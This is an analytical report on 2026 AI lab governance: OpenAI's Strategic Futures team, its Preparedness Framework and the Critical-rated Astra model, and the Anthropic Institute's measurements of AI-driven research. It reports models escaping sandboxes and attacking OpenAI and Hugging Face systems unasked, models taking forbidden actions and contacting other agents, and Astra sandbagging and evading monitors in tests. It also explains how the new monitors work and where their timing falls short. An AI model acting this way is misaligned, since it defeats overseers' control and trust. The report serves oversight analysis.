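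Ball named the Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, as one of his partners. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI had dissolved that team and given its duties to other groups. Strategic Futures can still work with those groups, but within weeks of starting it no longer had one obvious team to work with on catastrophic risks.

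OpenAI's job advertisement makes the role look less like internal governance. *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* describes a small research and writing group that works "like an internal think tank". It lists the post under Global Affairs, the part of the company that deals with governments. The Global Affairs listing may be only a label on a careers page, since Ball reports to Kwon, but it places the team close to the people who argue for OpenAI's interests.

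### What the team has published

The team publishes on a blog, *Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's page for the blog shows three posts by early November 2026, and Ball added a fourth on November 18. The first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), asks how a free society should change to protect individual rights once AI can do most of what people do. Ball considers concentration of power the most serious long-run risk.

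Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to follow orders, officials to run the state, and workers to pay taxes, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. If machines can do the policing and the paperwork, and data centres produce the taxable wealth, a government no longer needs most of its citizens. People could then lose control of their society even if they can still vote.

Ball wants powerful groups to check one another, but he does not want power spread as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions is also out of balance. He also wants people to be able to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation without giving up anonymity elsewhere. He admits that these principles conflict and does not yet say how to settle the conflicts. For example, restricting dangerous models to a few trusted companies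 would reduce the risk of misuse but give those companies more power.

His November essay, *The Silent Consensus*, grew out of a lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he attacked a belief he thinks is common in the industry, that AI will inevitably take over running companies and governments. As evidence, he said that people who held this belief five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has.

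That is a fair point against confident timetables, but it's weak evidence against the predicted outcome, because a forecast can get the outcome right even if it gets the date wrong. Ball conceded that he could be wrong. He thinks society may have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles if companies run entirely by AI start to beat those run by people.

Two other OpenAI employees, Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, wrote the remaining posts. Their first essay, which 腾讯科技's *OpenAI员工长文：AI 时代的文明岔路* summarizes and translates into Chinese, starts from the economic idea of complements, things that make each other more valuable, such as good ideas and the means to carry them out. Galileo's telescope needed two lenses and a tube, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations. If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories, factories and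 power supplies can test them, the shortage will be of means rather than ideas. In their second essay, *The future of the firm*, they ask among other things whether AI will give workers more or less control and whether it will widen gaps in pay.

This is closer to political philosophy and economics than to the testing rules in a safety framework. It may help readers think about where AI is heading, but it doesn't show whether the team has changed anything inside OpenAI.

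### How Strategic Futures differs from AGI Readiness

AGI Readiness wrote for specialists and governments, but Brundage also advised OpenAI's executives and board on the company's own gaps. Ball's visible audience is broader. Besides the blog and the Harvard lecture, he has given interviews, including one ahead of a forum in Spain (Berruezo, 2026, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*). His description of the team mentions work with the company's executives but not with the board. The board can halt a release, and an adviser who reaches it only through an executive depends on that executive to pass on bad news.

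Ball has more freedom to publish than Brundage, who left OpenAI partly because of its limits on publication. Ball says nobody at the company may approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book. The exceptions cover lawsuits, future products and other confidential plans. He would not have taken the job without this freedom.

These terms cover Ball's personal writing. According to the job advertisement, the program manager will coordinate "internal review and approval processes" for the team's own research and other publications. Posts on the blog carry a notice that they express only the writer's views, but readers can't tell from it whether anyone at OpenAI approved or changed the text. OpenAI publishes its official positions separately. For example, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers policy ideas under the company's name and drew more than 400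 responses.

### Economic research and the charge of advocacy

Economic research tests independence more directly, because its findings can hurt sales or strengthen the case for regulation. The group that left AGI Readiness for the chief economist's office studies how people use AI and how it affects jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* relays WIRED's report that he told colleagues the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said that at least one other member had left, and that the company had become reluctant to publish findings that made AI look bad for the economy.

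In reply, OpenAI told WIRED that the team does rigorous work to help the public and policymakers understand AI's effects, including possible disruption. Kwon, who now oversees Ball, told staff that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

The evidence on both sides is limited. Cunningham's reported message describes a tension, which is a milder charge than eWeek's headline, and most of the other claims come from unnamed people. OpenAI's reply explains the team's purpose but does not settle whether managers held back particular results. Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company that wants to be useful, but managers could also use it to justify delaying a worrying finding until they have something to offer in response.

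### Can a lab's employee be an independent analyst?

Ball has complained that readers now dismiss analysis like his as his employer's view. Critics reply that an employee's incentives are a fair reason for doubt. *Dean Ball*, a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, lists his OpenAI post first among his ties to industry. Dina treats his hiring as part of OpenAI's preparation for its stock-market debut.

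Ball is right that an employer's interest does not make an argument false. His claim that rulers with automated police would need less public consent rests on history and reasoning that anyone can examine. He was also writing about labs as a new kind of institution before OpenAI hired him. Readers who ignore everything written inside a lab will miss what insiders know and give employees less reason to speak candidly. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), Kwon called the prospect of disagreement "a good thing".

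The critics are right that freedom from editing is not the same as independence. The terms Ball published do not protect his job if he embarrasses the company. He said he expected no stark disagreements because he and OpenAI's leaders shared many objectives. The company may therefore never need to censor him, since it could hire someone whose views it likes. He also said he would adjust his tone to suit the role. Even if a writer is honest, incentives can affect which subjects he chooses and how strongly he argues, and readers cannot see the essays he decided not to write.

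An employee's incentives should count for more when outsiders cannot check the work. Outsiders can test Ball's political arguments against history and other people's arguments, but they cannot easily check a study based on private records of ChatGPT use, because OpenAI holds the data and decides which results to release. Doubt is more justified for the economic research than for most of Ball's essays, even though the research may look more objective. OpenAI could reduce that doubt by letting outside economists use the data, with privacy protections, and publish their findings without its approval. Anthropic faces the same problem with its in-house research body, the Anthropic Institute.

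Ball would show his independence most convincingly by publicly disagreeing with OpenAI on a specific decision that affects its income. His warning that no company should control the economy is compatible with almost any business plan, whereas opposing OpenAI's position on a particular bill, or calling for it to delay a particular model, would go against the company's interests. However, his exceptions for lawsuits and future products cover some of the subjects readers would most want him to discuss.

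## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its test in summer 2026

OpenAI's policy teams could advise against a risky model, but the rules for holding one back are in the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains the thresholds the company applied to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026.

### Risk categories and thresholds

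The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if staff can measure it and it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. The danger must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or irreversible. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that three kinds of ability met these criteria and set two thresholds for each.

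| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new attacks on such targets from a general goal |
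| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model with High capability makes a known danger considerably worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during its development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

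The company also lists abilities that it studies but has not set thresholds for, including working alone for long periods, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests). OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model combining strong cyber skills with long-range autonomy might weaken the company's control over every other risk by getting past its sandboxes and monitoring, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models did get past their sandboxes.

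### Who decides

The procedure has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on each new frontier model, using a version that rarely refuses requests. For each test they have chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper study by experts.
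3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that remains.
4. The Safety Advisory Group recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

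The Safety Advisory Group has little independence. Leadership appoints its members and chair, the members serve one-year terms, and leadership can decide without them. Only the board can overrule the chief executive. The group also commits to recommending steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". It can make a bad decision harder to defend, because OpenAI records its reasoning and employees may ask for a summary.

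The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in that area. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

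### The duty to halt

The most demanding rule applies at the Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this requires OpenAI to stop work on the model, which was a serious commitment in April 2025 because OpenAI had no Critical standard. The framework's long appendix of example safeguards covers only models at the High threshold.

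However, the duty ends once OpenAI has specified the standards, which it writes itself. The clause sets no minimum wait and doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standards or get outside approval for them. A milder passage requires extra safeguards during development for a model at or approaching the Critical level, but doesn't mention a halt. In the same passage, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that point.

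The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI decides when one has. A company could keep working on a model it suspects is Critical, build the safeguards, and formally classify it as Critical only once they are ready, so the halt would never take effect. OpenAI followed roughly this order with Astra, although it told the public about its suspicion within a day.

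### From the break-in to the release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could attack computer systems, with their safeguards reduced so that the tests would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November.

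OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The pause covered some of Astra's training.

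On August 6, OpenAI's staff concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), using the words "cannot rule out". It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

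Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* said this was possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* was more doubtful, counting at least three escapes from test environments in three weeks and asking whether the slowdown would survive commercial pressure.

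OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause had ended by then, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Staff were doing smaller runs first to check the safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Many other jobs involving Astra were on hold until engineers could move them into more secure environments.

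The account also described a new monitoring system, which covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and the biggest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

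OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the model, not counting the compute used to update it, though the figure varies widely between jobs. That is a lot of compute for a company short of chips, and using it for monitoring is stronger evidence of commitment than a statement of principle. The timings are less reassuring, because an hour may be enough to interrupt a long attack, but a model can copy a password in seconds.

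Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. It also noted that neither company was stopping.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. In its September 1 post *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra went on sale on September 3, 27 days after the first public warning. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI had then taken extra time over safety.

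The spokesperson's explanation fits OpenAI's chronology, which places the two-week training pause after the break-in. The framework led to the stricter rules of August 7, but the break-in had already stopped a good deal of work before anyone applied the Critical label. This makes the summer a weaker test of the framework than it first appears. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have paused training because of test scores alone.

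### The evidence that Astra was Critical

The case for the Critical rating came mainly from OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, with no hints. After 29 hours, it had a working attack against a version that turned out to lack some security protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to take full control within 12 hours.

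Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI cautioned in the system card that this score may be inflated, because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by using another it recalled.

Tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, gave a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a High rating, which would have meant fewer restrictions. It chose the stricter rating, which counts in favour of how it applied the framework.

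### The evidence for releasing it

OpenAI had to show that its safeguards dealt with two dangers: people using Astra to attack others, and Astra doing harm without being asked.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably in order to limit misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of the additional filters in the public product. Four private companies, which could see more of how the filters worked than a customer could, tried to break the complete set of protections and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI did find new methods through its own automated searches, and it added countermeasures.

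Much of the remaining protection comes from restricting access. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a sample attack proving that a flaw is real under its standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals. Defenders need this ability to decide which flaws to fix first, but it makes the vetting, and the security of each vetted account, much more important. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also interrupt other users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

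The evidence on Astra's own behaviour is encouraging but less certain. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A later test gave models access to a message board apparently used by other AI agents. In runs where GPT-5.6 Sol found the board, it tried to communicate 84% of the time and took a forbidden action 52% of the time. Astra tried to communicate 27% of the time and took no forbidden action. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not prove that a model is reliable. Astra may behave better when it recognizes a test.

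A more serious weakness is that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could underperform in tests undetected when researchers told it to, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors. OpenAI replied that most of these results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely to break rules. That is a fair answer for everyday use, but monitoring is most needed when a model does try to hide something, and the evidence about those cases had become worse.

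Undetected underperformance matters little for Astra's cyber rating, which was already the highest on the scale. It matters more for self-improvement, where OpenAI rated Astra below High. In one of the tests behind that rating, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was below the company's threshold for High. OpenAI has not reported that Astra held back in this test, but the rating depends on Astra having performed as well as it could.

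### Who approved the release

OpenAI states in the system card that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. The statement names no individuals, but under the framework the final decision belonged to Altman or a person he designated. The statement also does not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee, which had the right to review the decision. The committee may have examined the case closely or may have let the decision stand without doing so.

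OpenAI published only a summary of the Safeguards Report, because the full version contains details that could help attackers. That justifies withholding the full version from the public, but not from a trusted outside auditor. For now, outsiders can read only the test results that OpenAI selected and its conclusion that they were good enough.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI also reorganised its safety teams during this period. On July 10, WIRED reported a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) noted that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its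 safety organisation under a research leader.

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, its catastrophic-risk group, at the end of July. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, by then described as its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

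Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, observed that nobody disputes that the work was divided by subject, and that no one seems to have lost a job. The two accounts differ on whether specialists who work in different groups under the same manager are still a team, so the OECD's description of the team as dissolved, cited in the previous section, is contested. The change did not violate the framework's written procedure, which gives the formal decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board, but all three still rely on the specialists' reports.

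### Safety inside research, or a separate team

Putting safety staff inside research teams has practical advantages. They can change a model while it is still in training, whereas a separate team may see it only when it is nearly finished and delay is expensive. Much of the work that made Astra safer happened during training, including the work on refusals and on respecting security restrictions. The people who run the new monitoring must also understand a training run well enough to decide within half an hour whether to pause it. A safety team that lacks this knowledge, or has to ask researchers for access, will be slow to react.

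A separate team is better placed to notice risks that span several fields. A cyber specialist measures whether a model can break out of a sandbox, and an alignment researcher measures whether it would try. The break-in at Hugging Face depended on both the ability and the tendency to try. Constantin mainly criticised the new arrangement for leaving no single team with a view of all the risks. Having safety staff report to a research leader also creates a conflict of interest. The leader is responsible for producing better models quickly, so the staff may find it harder to argue for a delay. According to OpenAI, Jain has the overall view, and her organisation reports to an executive who runs both research and safety.

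OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a separate team can also be weak. The company set it up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. People familiar with the team later told the press that it never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that it had struggled to get computing power.

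The team had its own leaders, a public mission and a promised budget, but other executives controlled the chips. The 20% that OpenAI now devotes to monitoring is a share of the computing used in monitored work, not of all the computing the company owns. It is also harder to withhold, because a training run that uses tools is not allowed to go ahead without monitoring, so any manager who wants the run has to provide the computing for it. This is a reason to build safety into research, at least for routine protections.

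It helps less with deciding whether a model should be built or go on sale. OpenAI could keep its specialists in the research teams and add a small group that reads all their findings and reports directly to the board's committee. The Safety Advisory Group covers part of this role, but it answers to the same leadership that decides on releases.

### The search for a better framework

OpenAI concluded that its own rules were too narrow. In August it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The 2025 version mostly covers deployment. It applies to earlier stages only if OpenAI selects a checkpoint during development for review or a model reaches the Critical level. The July break-in happened during an internal evaluation, with safeguards deliberately reduced, before any release decision was due.

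Constantin (2026) described the plan as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, though OpenAI promised more loosely to "evolve" the framework. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to turn the practices into rules.

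OpenAI did not post that framework on its *Safety* news page between October 7 and November 9. It did post about Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards from research to public release. OpenAI has also called for labs to agree on shared limits.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new legal rules in California and the European Union. It applies to models above certain amounts of training computation, while the Preparedness Framework has no such minimum and includes practices that go beyond the law. The promise to halt at the Critical threshold is in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can change that promise through its ordinary procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes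 a recommendation and the leadership decides.

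## The Anthropic Institute and its reports from inside the company

OpenAI and other frontier labs choose which of their test results outsiders can read. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up an in-house body called the Anthropic Institute to publish more of what the company learns while building frontier AI and to work with outsiders on the risks. The company says the institute's advantage is "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess".

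### Staff and purpose

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, leads the institute and took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put its size at launch at about 30 people. They came from three existing teams:

- The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do.
- Societal Impacts studies how people use AI in the real world.
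- Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy.

The institute also began new work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind and a fellow at Yale Law School, joined to lead the legal work. Anton Korinek, an economics professor on leave from the University of Virginia, joined to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect the economic research to model training.

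A separate Public Policy team deals with governments. Anthropic expanded that team at the same time under Sarah Heck, a former White House official, and announced the company's first office in Washington. The team works on subjects where the company already has a position, including model transparency, export controls and protecting households from higher electricity bills. Because the two groups are separate, an economist at the institute can publish a result that is no use to the lobbyists. But Anthropic still uses the institute's work in politics. After the June report on AI that builds AI, the company planned to take the subject to lawmakers, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

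Anthropic's (2026) research agenda for the institute lists four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, new threats and how to withstand them, the behaviour of AI systems in real use, and AI-driven research. Its questions include how to measure the speed of AI research well enough to get early warning of recursive self-improvement, and how to run a "fire drill" that tests how lab leaders, boards and governments would make decisions if AI progress suddenly became explosive.

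Anthropic promises in the agenda that the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". The institute might persuade the company to release data it would otherwise keep private, or to release a model differently. Anthropic also expects the institute's work to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep the company acting for the long-term benefit of humanity. Neither the launch announcement nor the agenda gives the institute a vote on releases, so its formal role is advisory, much like that of Brundage's team at OpenAI. Other executives may find the co-founder who leads the institute harder to ignore than a senior adviser, though he also has more to lose if its findings hurt the company.

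### The evidence in "When AI builds itself"

In early May 2026, Clark gave AI a more than 60% chance of training its own successor from start to finish before 2029, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. A month later, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro set out the evidence for a trend in that direction. They argued that AI could build its own successor before most institutions are ready, but did not claim that it already could or that it certainly would.

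Much of their evidence concerns engineering. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and not their value. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate, as judged by a Claude model, rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76%.

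They also describe three tests of research skill.

The first measures whether a model can improve an experiment towards a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how much faster real training runs will become.

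In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

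The remaining test concerns judgement, which matters most for whether AI could run research alone. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

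These were moments when Anthropic already knew that the human could have done better. In a footnote, Favaro and Clark report that the models did better only about 20% of the time in 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong. If three in ten of researchers' decisions resembled the first group and the rest resembled the second, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better about a third of the time. Its advice could still be useful, but a researcher who always followed it would usually do worse.

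### Doubts about the productivity figures

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Favaro and Clark thought the true gain was probably somewhat lower, but found it plausible that many staff were doing their core work several times faster.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. People also struggle to estimate how much AI speeds up their work.

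Anthropic and the AI safety group Redwood Research also disagree about what a fourfold productivity gain would mean. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. If that is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace of progress. Redwood Research doubts the gain was that large and calls for credible measurements inside the labs to replace such estimates.

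Tom's Hardware also pointed out that Favaro and Clark do not separate the improvement due to AI helping to build AI from the improvement due to more chips, more data and human ideas. Their evidence shows that Claude is doing a growing share of the work and is getting better, but it does not show how much of Claude's improvement results from that work.

### Three futures and a conditional pause

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In one, progress stalls because larger models stop bringing large gains, or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely. Even if models never improve again, they expect major changes, because most of the economy has barely begun to use the ones that exist.

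In the future they consider most likely, AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction and judge the results. Productivity keeps compounding, but the slowest remaining step limits the pace, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already run into this problem when Claude produced code faster than people could review it.

In the last scenario, AI systems design and build their successors, and progress depends mainly on how much computing power they have. Favaro and Clark are least certain how alignment would turn out here. The models might discover better safety methods than people have found, or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might grow from one generation to the next until people lose control.

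They also answer the objection that choosing the right problems matters most in research and that people still do it. They reply that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the work Claude does best. This is a good argument for the second future but a weaker one for the third, because a system that builds its own successors has to choose its own directions, and the evidence that Claude can do so is the 129 hand-picked moments.

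Favaro and Clark think it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They expect that Anthropic would join a pause if other leading developers also stopped and everyone could verify it. In their view, one lab pausing alone would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which company leads. They promise that the institute will study how to verify a pause and bring together officials, researchers and other companies to discuss it.

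Fortune (2026) noted that the company urging a pause was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Claims of rapid self-improvement can attract investors as well as alarm them.

 

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected reactions to the report. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw in it "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", which can coexist. A conditional promise to pause requires nothing of Anthropic until its rivals agree, but research on verification would be useful whatever the company's motives.

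### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

On September 17, the institute replaced some of the staff estimates with a more systematic method in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposed measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic will publish these measurements regularly, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). The company expects the numbers to change if labs coordinate a slowdown, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged.

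For the first measure, Anthropic adopted a scale from the research group Epoch AI, where Ho, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
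3. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI took part.
4. A separate Claude evaluator rated each task's level of automation, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement.

AI "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it does most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Soni gives the starting point as 1% in March, which makes little difference to the trend. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached AL5.

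The rise partly reflects where the threshold is set. If an engineer had to correct Claude once on a task in February and not at all in August, Claude's contribution would have grown only a little, but the whole task would now count towards the 26%. Because so much of the work is already at the level of collaboration, a modest improvement could move many tasks past the threshold within months.

The figure also doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic works. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the total time would fall to 74% of the original, and Anthropic would work about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or it could be smaller, if staff use the time they save to check Claude's work.

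Several features of the method could make 26% too high:

- Claude models supplied the ratings. They may mistake a large contribution for leadership, or miss guidance that a person gave.
- Agents leave detailed records of what they do, while people do some of their most important thinking in conversation or in their heads. A sample of written records may therefore contain too much of the agents' work.
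- Staff now give Claude jobs that nobody would have done before, such as long-postponed repairs to old code. These jobs raise Claude's share without replacing any human work.

Other features could make it too low. If Claude does nearly all of a task and a person steps in once, the task may not count at all. The evaluator may also rate a task too cautiously if the records do not show how much Claude did. Anthropic's list of tasks comes from July, so it would miss any new kinds of work that agents took on in August.

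Anthropic has conflicting interests in reporting a high figure, which helps it market Claude but also gives lawmakers a reason to regulate the company. Outside researchers could test the ratings by scoring a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's scores.

They would find it harder to compare labs. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This may or may not be close to the level of ability that Anthropic's figures describe. Each company chose its own measure, so the public can't tell which lab has automated more of its research.

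### Oversight of AI agents

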